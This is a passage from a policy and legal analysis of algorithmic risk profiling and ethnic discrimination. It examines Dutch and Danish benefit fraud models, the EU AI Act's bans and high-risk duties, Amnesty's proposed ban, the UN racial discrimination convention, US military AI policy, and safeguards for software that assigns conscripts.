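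By 2025 nearly 70,000 parents had applied for compensation, and the state had recognised about 40,000 of them as victims. These figures measure the harm from the whole policy, because many of the parents came under suspicion through fraud investigations rather than the model.

### Denmark's "Model Abroad"

The Danish benefits agency, Udbetaling Danmark, uses about 60 algorithms to look for fraud in pensions, parental and sick leave, student grants and other payments. Amnesty International examined redacted data on four of them, according to Fortune's *Denmark’s renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024). One, Model Abroad, looks for people who still receive benefits after leaving the country without saying so. It uses citizenship, and Amnesty found it gave priority to people with ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. Amnesty called this direct discrimination.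 It also reported that 90% of the cases opened because of the algorithm turned out not to be fraud.

The agency replied that citizenship is not sensitive personal data. It also rejected Amnesty's view that its fraud controls probably amount to social scoring, which the AI Act bans. The first reply is correct as a narrow point of law, because European data-protection rules list racial or ethnic origin as sensitive but not citizenship. But citizenship can be a good proxy for ethnic origin, and the Dutch regulator found the use of nationality discriminatory.

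The 90% figure is hard to judge without knowing how common this fraud is. Suppose 2% of 100,000 claimants have secretly moved abroad. Checking 5,000 people at random would find about 100 of them, while a model that is right about 10% of the 5,000 people it flags would find 500. The model would find five times as many cases as random checks, but would still put 4,500 innocent people under investigation. If most of those 4,500 were foreign citizens, the model could be useful to the agency and also very unfair to foreign citizens. To check for this, an auditor would need to know how many innocent people the model flags in each group.

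### Uses that the Act bans

Article 5 of the *EU AI Act* (2024) prohibits a few uses, including social scoring, some crime prediction and some biometric categorisation. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission announced that enforcement would begin on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

Social scoring means rating people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics. The Act bans it if the score leads to treatment that is out of proportion to people's behaviour, or that harms them in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. The form in Urumqi that took points off residents for being Uyghur or praying daily would be a clear example if an AI system in Europe produced the scores. Denmark's fraud controls are a much less certain example. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines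 on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe a system that predicts benefit fraud from demographic, behavioural and financial data, and treat it as high-risk provided it does not amount to banned social scoring. The Commission evidently thinks some such fraud scores are lawful.

The ban on crime prediction covers systems that rely solely on a profile or personality traits to assess the risk of a person committing a crime. It does not stop the police from using software to assess someone whom verifiable facts already link to a crime.

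The Act also prohibits biometric systems that infer a person's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, among other things, from their face or other bodily data. The ban lists race but not ethnic origin, and it exempts some sorting of biometric data in law enforcement. A permitted system that infers a sensitive characteristic from someone's face or voice is still high-risk. Names are not biometric data, so the ban would not stop a ministry from guessing people's ethnicity from a list of surnames, although data-protection law would normally restrict this.

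### The list of high-risk uses

Annex III of the Act, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, lists high-risk uses in eight areas. The table gives examples from the five areas that matter most for assignment. Its examples of uses not subject to the duties come mainly from the Commission's draft guidelines.

| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Deciding admissions; assigning pupils to schools | Answering general questions about admissions |
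| Employment | Selecting, promoting or dismissing people; allocating tasks by behaviour or traits | Compiling attendance records for managers |
| Public benefits | Judging who is eligible; flagging claims for fraud checks | Assessing companies' claims for costs |
| Policing | Assessing whether a particular person will offend; profiling suspects | Mapping which neighbourhoods will have more crime |
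| Migration | Assessing the risk a traveller poses; helping to examine asylum or visa applications | Filing scanned visa documents in fixed folders |

The Dutch and Danish models would fall under public benefits, because the guidelines include systems that only flag applications for an official to investigate. A flag can delay or suspend a payment even if the official later finds nothing wrong. The migration uses are narrower than they sound. A tool that recommends where an accepted refugee should live does not clearly fit any of them.

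The Act leaves a larger gap for tax checks. The guidelines exclude tax relief from the public benefits category, and the Act's preamble excludes the administrative work of tax authorities from the policing category. A European tax office could therefore use an audit model with a racial skew like the American one without having to meet the high-risk duties.

*Article 6*, on the European Commission's website, lets the builder of a listed system claim an exemption if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, checks past decisions for patterns or prepares material for an assessment. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. According to the draft guidelines, requiring an official to approve each result does not change a system's class.

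The guidelines define profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person. Sorting people by age, sex and height is not necessarily profiling, because it may involve no prediction or judgement. Yet the European Commission's examples for education treat a system that assigns pupils by address, siblings and free places as profiling. It is hard to see why using an address requires more judgement than using a height. The final guidelines may resolve this, but they will not be binding. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

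The Act applies only to AI systems, which infer how to produce their results, and its preamble excludes software that just follows rules written by people. The Dutch benefits model learned from past cases, so it would count as an AI system. A points table like DUO's student profile might not, despite its skewed results. An agency could therefore avoid the Act's duties by replacing its model with a hand-written checklist that has the same skew.

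### Why these uses are high-risk

The Act's preamble gives four main reasons for classing such uses as high-risk. People depend on the decision, the authority has much more power than they do, a system can repeat past discrimination, and its results can be hard to challenge. Some of these are also criteria the Commission must consider before adding a use to the high-risk list.

Public benefits are included mainly because people who apply for essential benefits typically rely on them and are in a vulnerable position towards the authority, as the draft guidelines note. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* gives much the same reason for migration systems. The Dutch case fits this reasoning well, because parents had already spent the money on childcare when the authority demanded it back. But the repayment rule made a failed check ruinous, and the AI Act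 does not regulate repayment rules. A perfectly fair model would have spread the ruin more evenly between nationalities.

Both cases also involve very unequal power. Danish law lets the benefits agency search public databases on where residents live, where they travel and who their relatives are. Amnesty could get only redacted data about a few of the algorithms. In the Netherlands, parents did not know why the authority had picked them, and it withheld relevant documents even from judges.

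The Commission warns that systems in education can perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination, and the Act's preamble raises the same concern about employment. This concern explains less of what went wrong with benefits. The Dutch model could have picked up a skew from past applications, but it used nationality because people chose to include it. Denmark also chose to use citizenship, and better training data would not have corrected either decision.

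To challenge a result, people have to find out that a system treated them differently and then persuade a court that the result was unlawful. The Act mostly addresses the first step. A Danish claimant who gets a letter asking for proof of residence may never learn that citizenship contributed to the check. Dutch parents did go to court, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayments. An explanation of the risk score would have been little use to them while judges considered the repayment demand lawful.

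### The duties

The Act places some duties for high-risk systems on the provider, which develops the system, and others on the deployer, which uses it. A public agency that builds its own model is both. The table compares the main duties with the two benefit cases.

| Duty | What it requires | What it might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | The provider identifies and reduces risks to people's rights throughout the system's life | Developers would have had to consider the risks of using nationality |
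| Data quality | The provider uses relevant, representative data and examines it for bias | Tests might have revealed the skew before anyone used the model |
| Logging | The system records its operation, and the deployer keeps the logs for at least six months | Investigators could have traced flags, but many Dutch cases took years to come to light |
| Human oversight | Trained people can understand, override and stop the system | Probably little, since staff already reviewed the flagged cases |
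| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Before first use, a public body describes who may be harmed, how, and what it will do about it | The Dutch authority might have noticed what a failed check would cost a family |

Deployers must also tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, with exceptions for the police. Anyone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role.

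The impact assessment is the duty best suited to the Dutch problem because it covers the consequences of a decision as well as the software. The public body sends the results to the supervisory authority. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which amended the Act in July 2026, lets the body reuse parts of the privacy assessment that data-protection law already requires. This saves work, but a privacy assessment may barely cover consequences such as debt. The Act also doesn't set a level of expected harm at which an agency must abandon the system.

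The Act also sets no limit on how unequal the results may be. Orwat points out in Ozkul's collection that it refers to fairness measures but leaves open whether the Commission, a standards body, the developer or the company that certifies the system decides which error rates are acceptable. Terms such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy also allow a developer to weigh discrimination against the cost of preventing it. If a new model flagged one ethnic group twice as often as another, the agency would have to examine the difference, but the Act gives no threshold at which it must stop using the model.

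### Using ethnic data to look for bias

Calculating such a ratio requires data on ethnicity. The Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendments moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. The European Union explained that bias can also come from how an organisation uses a system, giving the example of risk scores for public permits.

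The permission is narrow. Processing must be strictly necessary for detecting or correcting bias, and the organisation has to meet several further conditions:

- No other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job.
- Only authorised people can see the data, which the organisation protects with measures such as replacing names with codes.
- It does not pass the data to anyone else.
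- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the storage period has ended, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed the data.

These conditions reduce the danger that an official will use the same data to sort people. They also make repeated audits harder, because an agency that deletes the data after one audit has to collect it again for the next. The ban on sharing could prevent an agency from giving individual records to an outside auditor. A statistics office can avoid that problem by releasing only totals, as in the DUO case.

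Article 4a does not provide agencies with data on ethnicity, and most European governments have no record of their residents' ethnicity. An agency would have to ask people, use a substitute such as parents' birthplace, or guess from names. A guess about someone's ethnicity is also sensitive data, so the same conditions would apply to it.

### Systems for armies and security services

Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose rather than the type of organisation, so it also covers a private contractor or civilian agency working for an army. The preamble gives two main reasons: national security remains each member state's responsibility, and international law is the more suitable framework for military AI. The second reason is persuasive for weapons but weaker for conscription, because assigning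 a conscript to the infantry rather than a signals unit is more like an employer's decision than an attack on an enemy. Limits on military assignment systems therefore have to come from international rules, national law and armies' own policies.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If an army lends its personnel software to a civilian ministry, the Act applies to the civilian use. A developer that sells one product for both military and civilian purposes must also make it comply with the Act. Some conscription systems might fall outside the exclusion too, because several European countries send conscientious objectors to hospitals or social services. A program that assigned both soldiers and objectors would not have an exclusively military purpose. Such a program still might not be high-risk, because Annex III covers recruitment and work but does not mention compulsory service.

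### Three invented systems

The table applies the Act to a school placement tool, a conscript assignment tool and three versions of a police risk score.

| System | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A city assigns 3,000 pupils to schools by address, siblings and free places | High-risk | Annex III includes school assignment, and the Commission treats this as profiling |
| An army's model recommends a unit for each conscript | Outside the Act | Its purpose is exclusively military |
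| Police score young men by age, home district and relatives' convictions to predict who will commit a crime | Banned | The score rests solely on a profile |
| Police score arrested suspects for the risk of reoffending, using the facts of the case | High-risk | Verifiable facts already link each person to a crime |
| Police score streets for the risk of burglary | Not high-risk | The score is not about a particular person |

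The school tool could separate ethnic groups even if its data had no field for ethnicity. If it keeps journeys short and most of group B live near one school, most of B's children will go there. The city would have to examine the tool for bias and assess the risk to pupils' rights. But the Act does not require mixed schools, and the city could still keep journeys short if it had good reasons to.

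The conscript tool could do much more harm, yet none of these duties apply to it. It could send everyone from one ethnic group to the infantry, as the model did in the invented example. If a construction company used the same model to allocate dangerous jobs based on workers' traits, the model would be high-risk under the Act.

Among the police scores, the street map is the least regulated because the Commission reasons that a map does not evaluate individuals. A burglary map can be useful, but it may have some of the same effects as the banned score, and residents may care little whether the software picked them or their street. If one ethnic group lives mainly on the streets with the highest scores, extra patrols will stop more of its members. The offences those patrols record could also feed back into the scores.

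An intelligence service could use even the banned version if it did so exclusively for national security. The boundary between national security and policing would matter most in counter-terrorism, where police and intelligence services often investigate the same people and may share software.

### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amendments entered into force six days earlier and postponed them.

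| Type of system | Date |
|---|---|
| Annex III systems that enter use on or after the start date | 2 December 2027 |
| Public authorities' older Annex III systems | By 2 August 2030 |
| Other older Annex III systems | Only if their design changes significantly after 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The EU's own large databases for migration and policing have a separate deadline at the end of 2030. Permission to use sensitive data for bias checks took effect with the amendments, so an agency can test its models more than a year before it has to.

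The long transition for public authorities gives them a reason to start using systems early. A benefits agency that starts using a risk model in November 2027 has until August 2030 to comply, unless it significantly changes the design, while an agency that starts in January 2028 has to comply immediately. Other laws still apply in the meantime, including data-protection and equality law, which the Dutch regulator relied on for its finding about nationality.

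The amendments also weakened public scrutiny of exemptions. Developers who decide that a listed system is not high-risk must still register it, but they no longer have to publish a summary of their reasons. Supervisory authorities can ask for the full assessment, but a journalist or claimant would now find it harder to learn why a system was exempt.

### Amnesty's call for a ban

Amnesty International considers the duties inadequate. Its *Automating Suspicion* (June 2026) calls on all states to prohibit risk profiling in policing, migration and social security, even when a person makes the final decision. The ban would cover simple rule-based profiles as well as machine learning, so it would close the gap for hand-written checklists.

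Amnesty's argument draws on its earlier investigations and 133 academic publications. It objects on scientific grounds that governments cannot directly measure a person's risk of committing fraud, so they train models on substitutes such as past errors in benefit claims. Those errors include honest mistakes and reflect whom officials chose to check. Deleting ethnicity or postcode from the data does not solve this, because even missed medical appointments can act as a proxy for them.

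Amnesty also argues that human oversight comes too late. By the time an official reviews a flag, the system has already marked the flagged person as a suspect, and the extra checks will find more violations in the targeted group. This is a strong objection to relying on oversight, and the Dutch student checks support it, since the skew grew when staff chose whom to visit.

The student checks also raise a problem for the ban, because an agency without a risk profile still has to decide whom to check, and leaving the choice to officials may give worse results. Random checks would treat groups equally, but would find less fraud for the same effort and bother more innocent people for each case found. Amnesty rejects this defence of profiling because it does not think a higher detection rate can justify singling out a marginalised group. It wants governments to show instead that profiling reduces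 fraud or crime overall, which they have rarely done.

Amnesty goes further than its evidence when it calls risk profiling inherently discriminatory. That claim requires that no profile could ever be justified, yet Amnesty describes the effectiveness of profiling only as "at best, subject to debate". The simulations of American tax audits, in which a different goal reversed the racial skew, suggest that a profile's design affects whether it discriminates. A narrower rule against using nationality or citizenship, which Amnesty urged on Denmark in 2024, would have removed the clearest fault in both benefit cases but would not have dealt with proxies.

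### Complaints about the burden

Companies and some governments have complained that the Act is too burdensome. More than 110 EU-based businesses lobbied for a two-year pause in enforcing the high-risk rules, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. In June 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, also called for a pause and described the rules as confusing.

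There was a reasonable case for delaying the duties on high-risk systems. The Commission missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on these systems and published only a draft in May, less than three months before the duties were due to start. The technical standards that tell developers how to comply were also late, so a small company could hardly test its product against them. Many of the national bodies that would check developers' compliance were late too. In the preamble to the amendments, the European Union accepted that the burden had become heavier than expected.

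This argument is weaker for public agencies. They already had until 2030 to make older systems comply, and they do not need a finished standard to work out how often a model flags foreign citizens who have done nothing wrong. Delay is also worse for the people they assess than for most customers of a private firm, because a parent who needs childcare benefit cannot get it elsewhere.

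## Rules for military and security uses

An army that assigns conscripts by software still has to obey the international ban on racial discrimination, which makes no exception for armed forces. Most rules written specifically for AI protect conscripts less, because they either exclude the military or are voluntary. The debate about bias in military AI is mainly about whom an army attacks, not how it treats its own soldiers.

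### The convention on racial discrimination

The International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination, adopted in 1965, covers distinctions based on "race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin" whose purpose or effect is to impair people's equal enjoyment of their rights. A posting rule can therefore breach the convention even if nobody meant it to discriminate. States that join must not discriminate, must change laws that cause discrimination, and must give victims an effective remedy.

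"Descent" probably covers clan. In 2002 the committee that monitors the convention interpreted the word to include caste and similar systems of inherited status, although India has long denied that it covers caste. Somali minorities whom the large clans treat as inferior fit the committee's interpretation well. It is less clear that a Kazakh zhuz fits, because people inherit their membership but the three groupings are not clearly ranked.

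The International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination gives less protection against sorting by citizenship than by ethnicity. In 2021, in a case between Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, the International Court of Justice held that "national origin" in the convention does not include current nationality. Anyone using the convention to challenge a model that selects by citizenship would therefore have to show that the model disadvantaged an ethnic group.

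The convention allows temporary measures to help disadvantaged groups, so an army can lawfully reserve posts for a clan it used to exclude. The army must end the measure once it has achieved its aim. Somalia's 4.5 formula would be hard to defend as such a measure, since it has lasted 26 years and gives the minorities only half a share.

### General Recommendation 36

The Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination's main guidance on algorithms is its *General recommendation No. 36 (2020) on preventing and combating racial profiling*. According to Moeckli's *Introductory Note to General Recommendation No. 36 (2020)*, the committee has 18 independent experts, and 182 states have ratified the convention it monitors. Its general recommendations are authoritative guidance on what the treaty requires, but they are not themselves binding.

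Under the recommendation, police engage in racial profiling if any of the grounds listed in the convention influences "to any degree" whom they investigate. This is stricter than some of the definitions it reviews, which cover only profiling without a reasonable justification. It asks states that use algorithmic profiling to:

- set the system's purpose and limits before buying it;
- check for discriminatory effects before and during use, and involve the groups affected;
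- disclose that they use the system, explain how it works and let researchers examine the code;
- have independent bodies monitor it, and avoid using it if the risk of discrimination is high.

It also wants states to publish anonymised statistics on identity checks and similar measures, broken down by ethnic group.

These requests apply to police work, including border checks and counter-terrorism, so they would cover Xinjiang's platform and a police search for draft evaders. The committee expressly excluded other uses of AI from the recommendation, which therefore gives no specific advice to a draft board assigning conscripts to the infantry or the signals corps. Its warnings about proxies and biased data are equally relevant to such a board, and the convention's duties still bind the board.

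Enforcement is weak. States are supposed to report every two years, though many are late, and the committee replies with public findings that it cannot enforce. In 2023 it used this procedure to criticise Russia for disproportionately recruiting ethnic minorities and Indigenous peoples, according to ADC Memorial's *The UN CERD found the Russian Federation responsible for numerous violations*. Sawt Beirut quotes a committee member, Mehrdad Payandeh, describing "alleged forced mobilization and conscription" that disproportionately affected these groups. The finding confirms that the convention covers call-up, but it does not settle whether officials picked men by ethnicity. Bessudnov's data on war deaths suggest that region mattered more.

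Individuals can complain to the committee only if their state has accepted this procedure and they have first tried the remedies available in that state. Kazakhstan and Russia have accepted it, but the United States, China, Afghanistan and Somalia have not. Myanmar never joined the convention, and The Gambia's case against it relied on the Genocide Convention instead.

States can also sue each other. Ukraine took Russia to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2024 that Russia had breached the convention by restricting schooling in Ukrainian in Crimea. The court rejected Ukraine's other claims of racial discrimination. The case took seven years, which is longer than most conscripts serve.

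### American policy up to 2025

The United States once had the most detailed public rules on AI in national security. The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles in February 2020, as Lopez reported in *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020). One of them, "equitable", committed the Pentagon to "take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities". The principle applied beyond weapons, so it could cover promotions and postings, but it set no test that a system had to pass.

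The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) was more specific. It prohibited agencies from using AI with the intent or purpose to "unlawfully disadvantage an individual based on their ethnicity, national origin, race", sex or religion, among other grounds. It also banned inferring a person's ethnicity or religion "relying solely on biometrics data". Neither ban would have stopped accidental skew through a proxy such as schooling, because the first required intent and the second covered only inferences from biometrics. The second therefore also allowed guesses from names, as did the EU's ban.

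The framework classed some permitted uses as "high-impact", including identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or police action, and labeling someone a suspected terrorist or insider threat. A separate class covered decisions about staff, such as hiring, judging performance or health, and "determining whether to promote, demote, or terminate employees".

The examples did not include postings, but the general definition probably covered them, since it included AI whose output was a significant basis for a decision that materially affected an individual service member. The definition less clearly covered a man waiting for a call-up notice, because he was neither a service member nor someone with a job offer.

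Agencies had to assess the risks of systems in both classes, test them in realistic conditions and look for significant differences in performance between demographic groups. For personnel systems, they also had to tell people when AI had contributed to an adverse decision and offer to have a person reconsider it where practicable.

### What is in force in December 2026

The framework no longer applies. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded the Biden administration's national-security memorandum on AI "and associated guidance". The new memorandum requires agencies to respect the Constitution, civil liberties and privacy law, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. It has no list of banned or high-impact uses. EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing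 Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to rights.

A replacement policy on governing AI in national security systems was due within 90 days, by 3 September. No public version seems to exist.

The Pentagon had changed course even earlier. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said "Gone are the days of equitable AI" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). He redefined responsible AI as truthful AI that the department uses securely and lawfully. The Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon, ordered officials to bring all AI guidance into line with its new strategy. This leaves little of the 2020 principle on unintended bias, though it is unclear whether anyone formally withdrew it.

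In current American policy, "bias" often means ideological slant rather than unequal treatment of ethnic groups. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that purchasing guidance issued in October requires language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. A contractor might have to show that a chatbot does not favour diversity policies, but the guidance would not require anyone to check whether a model for screening promotions, such as the army's random forest, rejects Black soldiers at a higher rate than others.

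The White House budget office issued separate rules, M-25-21, for civilian uses in April 2025. They treat AI as high-impact when it is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights. Agencies must then test the system, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal.

These civilian rules may protect soldiers better than the national-security rules do. The civilian rules exclude national security systems, but the legal definition of such systems generally leaves out routine personnel-management software, unless it qualifies for another reason, such as holding classified data. M-25-21 could therefore cover an unclassified army program for promotions. It could also cover software at the Selective Service System, which is a civilian agency.

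| Rule | Relevance to call-up, postings and promotions | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 "equitable" principle | Steps against unintended bias | Abandoned in practice |
| 2024 national-security framework | Ban on intentional ethnic disadvantage; notice and reconsideration for staff | Rescinded |
| NSPM-11 | General duty to respect rights and the law | In force |
| Policy to replace the framework | Unknown | No public version |
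| M-25-21 | Testing, oversight and appeals | In force outside national security systems |
| Purchasing rules for language models | Political neutrality of answers | In force |

Older laws apply even if AI policy changes. The constitutional guarantee of equal protection covers the armed forces, and the draft statute forbids discrimination by "race or color" in selecting people for service.

### The Council of Europe and the REAIM summits

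The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires states to respect equality and the ban on discrimination throughout an AI system's life. But under article 3, "matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention". Software that assigns conscripts to posts very probably counts as national defence, in which case the treaty does not protect conscripts, even in countries that have ratified it.

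States need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international human rights law. An intelligence agency's watchlist would come under this provision.

The defence exclusion reflects the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949, which keeps national defence out of its work. Yet the Council's own court, the European Court of Human Rights, does review military personnel decisions. In *Konstantin Markin v. Russia* (2012), it ruled that the Russian army had discriminated against a serviceman by refusing him the parental leave it gave to women.

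REAIM, a series of intergovernmental summits on responsible military AI, deals directly with armies, but its texts are voluntary. The 2023 summit in The Hague produced a call to action, and the 2024 summit in Seoul produced a Blueprint for Action that lists bias in data and algorithms among the risks. At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, but the United States and China did not.

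A separate political declaration, which the United States launched in 2023, asks states to take steps to minimise unintended bias in military AI. Sasha Baker, a Pentagon official quoted on the website of the US Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing, described it as a basis for common understanding and exchanging best practices. A conscript could not rely on any of these texts in court.

### Bias as a problem of targeting

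The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has done much of the detailed work on what "bias" should mean in military systems. SIPRI researchers Blanchard and Bruun distinguish a neutral meaning from a moral one. In the neutral sense, a self-driving car trained in London is biased because it drives better there than elsewhere. In the moral sense, bias is systematic unfairness to a group. They suggest that governments use the moral sense and define bias as systematically skewed performance that makes a military system behave in unjustifiably different ways depending on characteristics such as race, gender or class.

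They group the sources of bias under three headings. A posting system could suffer from all of them:

| Source | Military example from SIPRI | Equivalent in a posting system |
|---|---|---|
| Society | Past surveillance concentrated on certain places or groups | One group had worse schools |
| Data processing and development | Developers use age or gender as a sign that someone is a fighter | Developers use home district as a sign of skill |
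| Use | A tool trained on rural data fails in a city | An army uses a peacetime model in a mass mobilisation |

The right-hand column does not come from the SIPRI paper. Blanchard and Bruun cover only decisions with humanitarian consequences, mainly targeting but also surveillance and the distribution of aid. They do not discuss how an army chooses or posts its own soldiers.

In a 2025 post on the Red Cross's law and policy blog, Bruun and Bo describe two ways bias can harm civilians. A system may wrongly identify them as a threat, for instance because it treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of the enemy when migrant workers also use them. Or it may fail to detect them, as could happen to people in wheelchairs if the training data include too few of them. Bruun and Bo argue that reducing such bias may be a legal duty, because the laws of war require armies to take constant care to spare civilians.

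That argument does not apply to conscription, since the laws of war contain few rules on how a state treats its own troops. There are exceptions, such as the ban on an occupying power forcing the inhabitants of occupied territory to serve in its army.

Bruun and Bo's two main remedies are representative data and human judgement, and neither is enough for postings. In the invented infantry example, the training file was perfectly representative because it contained all 1,000 conscripts, yet the model still made the skew worse. Blanchard and Bruun accept the general point that accurate data can reproduce an unfair world. Human judgement can also add to a skew, as it did in the Dutch student checks. Bruun and Bo also recognise that making data more representative can mean collecting more information about local people, which reduces their privacy.

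Researchers understandably start with targeting, where a mistake can kill someone within minutes. But an army may use software to assign every conscript in the country to a unit, and that assignment can affect who dies in a war.

### Secrecy, speed and sovereignty

Secrecy is one of governments' three main arguments for exempting military systems from ordinary AI law. An enemy could use detailed posting data to work out the size, location and weaknesses of units, and conscripts who knew the assignment rules might exploit them.

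This is a good reason to hide unit lists, but not group totals for a whole branch. In the infantry example, the army could publish that conscripts from group B were 2.4 times as likely to join the infantry without revealing where any unit was. Those totals would also be enough to detect the problem. The two groups' infantry rates differed by 35 percentage points, while filling the 320 infantry places at random would produce a gap of more than about 7 points only one year in twenty.

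The Department of War wrote in its strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers". Defense One (2026) also counts ethical considerations among these blockers, which goes slightly beyond the text, since the strategy deals with them in a separate passage.

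Speed matters much less for annual postings than when a missile is approaching. The US Army's algorithm for inviting officers to command assessments saved several weeks, so spending a few days checking the list for bias would still have saved most of that time. A sudden mobilisation would allow less time for checks, so an army should test its call-up software in peacetime.

The third argument, that defence belongs to each state and outsiders should not run its army, is a reason for a country to write its own rules rather than have none. A parliament could apply most of the EU's high-risk duties to its conscription software without giving any foreign body access to it. Almost every state has also already accepted international obligations under the convention on racial discrimination.

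### Safeguards that could work under secrecy

Four safeguards would not require an army to publish its code or its unit lists.

| Safeguard | What it can do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Find a skew in secret data | Auditors answer to officials who want the system |
| Inspector general or parliament | Question ministers and senior officers | Government withholds files or dismisses the inspector |
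| Limits on recorded fields | Make direct sorting harder, even for a later government | Proxies remain, and audits become harder |
| Appeal | Correct a mistake about one person | One posting does not reveal a pattern |

Internal auditors, who have the easiest access, should compare the groups' postings as well as their error rates, both overall and among people with similar qualifications. The White House's 2024 framework told agencies to look for differences in performance, such as accuracy, between demographic groups. But a program that copied the schooling rule in the infantry example would be 100% accurate for both groups and still send people from group B to the infantry far more often than people from group A.

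They also need rules that their superiors cannot easily set aside. Under the framework, agencies could waive a safeguard for up to a year at a time, but had to publish how many waivers they had granted. That was a sensible compromise, because a sudden rise in waivers would have alerted Congress without revealing any system. The Pentagon's new strategy creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. That board could waive a bias check that exists only in departmental policy, so a legislature that wants one should put it in law.

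An inspector from outside the chain of command can be more independent. The American audits of Afghanistan's payroll system are a good precedent because inspectors examined individual records and published the number of faults without naming soldiers. But the US defence secretary can block an inspector general's investigation of certain sensitive matters, although the inspector must then inform Congress. The president can also remove inspectors general, and Trump dismissed the Pentagon's in January 2025.

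Germany's parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces is better protected because parliament elects the commissioner. Any soldier can write to the office directly, and the commissioner can demand files and visit units unannounced. The defence minister may refuse a request only for compelling reasons of secrecy and must justify the refusal to parliament's defence committee. Such an office could notice that most complaints about postings came from one region and then ask for the figures.

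Parliamentary committees can also hold closed hearings, but whether they do depends on political will. After NSPM-11, Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI was endangering Americans, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. A senator in the minority party can ask for hearings but usually cannot make a committee hold them.

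An army can limit its records without disclosing anything. Kazakhstan, for example, could remove nationality from the lists that go with conscripts to their units and give it only to a statistics office, which would report totals to an auditor. This protects people best if it happens before a government wants to misuse the data. The Pentagon, by contrast, is widening access to its data generally. Its strategy lets the chief AI office order the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and anyone who refuses must justify the refusal within seven days. A rule that kept ethnicity out of personnel systems would need an explicit exception from such a policy.

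Appeals are the weakest of the four against a skew between groups, but they can correct a wrong medical grade or a missing qualification. Secrecy need not rule out appeals. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence agencies, can examine secret evidence without showing it to the complainant. A similar tribunal could examine the army's group totals when a conscript alleged discrimination. General Recommendation 36 also encourages states to consider collective claims, which would suit cases where no single letter is enough to prove discrimination.

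American service members have little chance of compensation for discrimination. In *Chappell v. Wallace* (1983), five Navy sailors said that their superiors had denied them desirable duties and given them poor evaluations because of their race. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that they could not sue the officers for damages, because such cases would disrupt military discipline. The sailors could still use the military's internal complaints system. If software had recommended those decisions, they would have needed someone within that system able and willing to examine the software.
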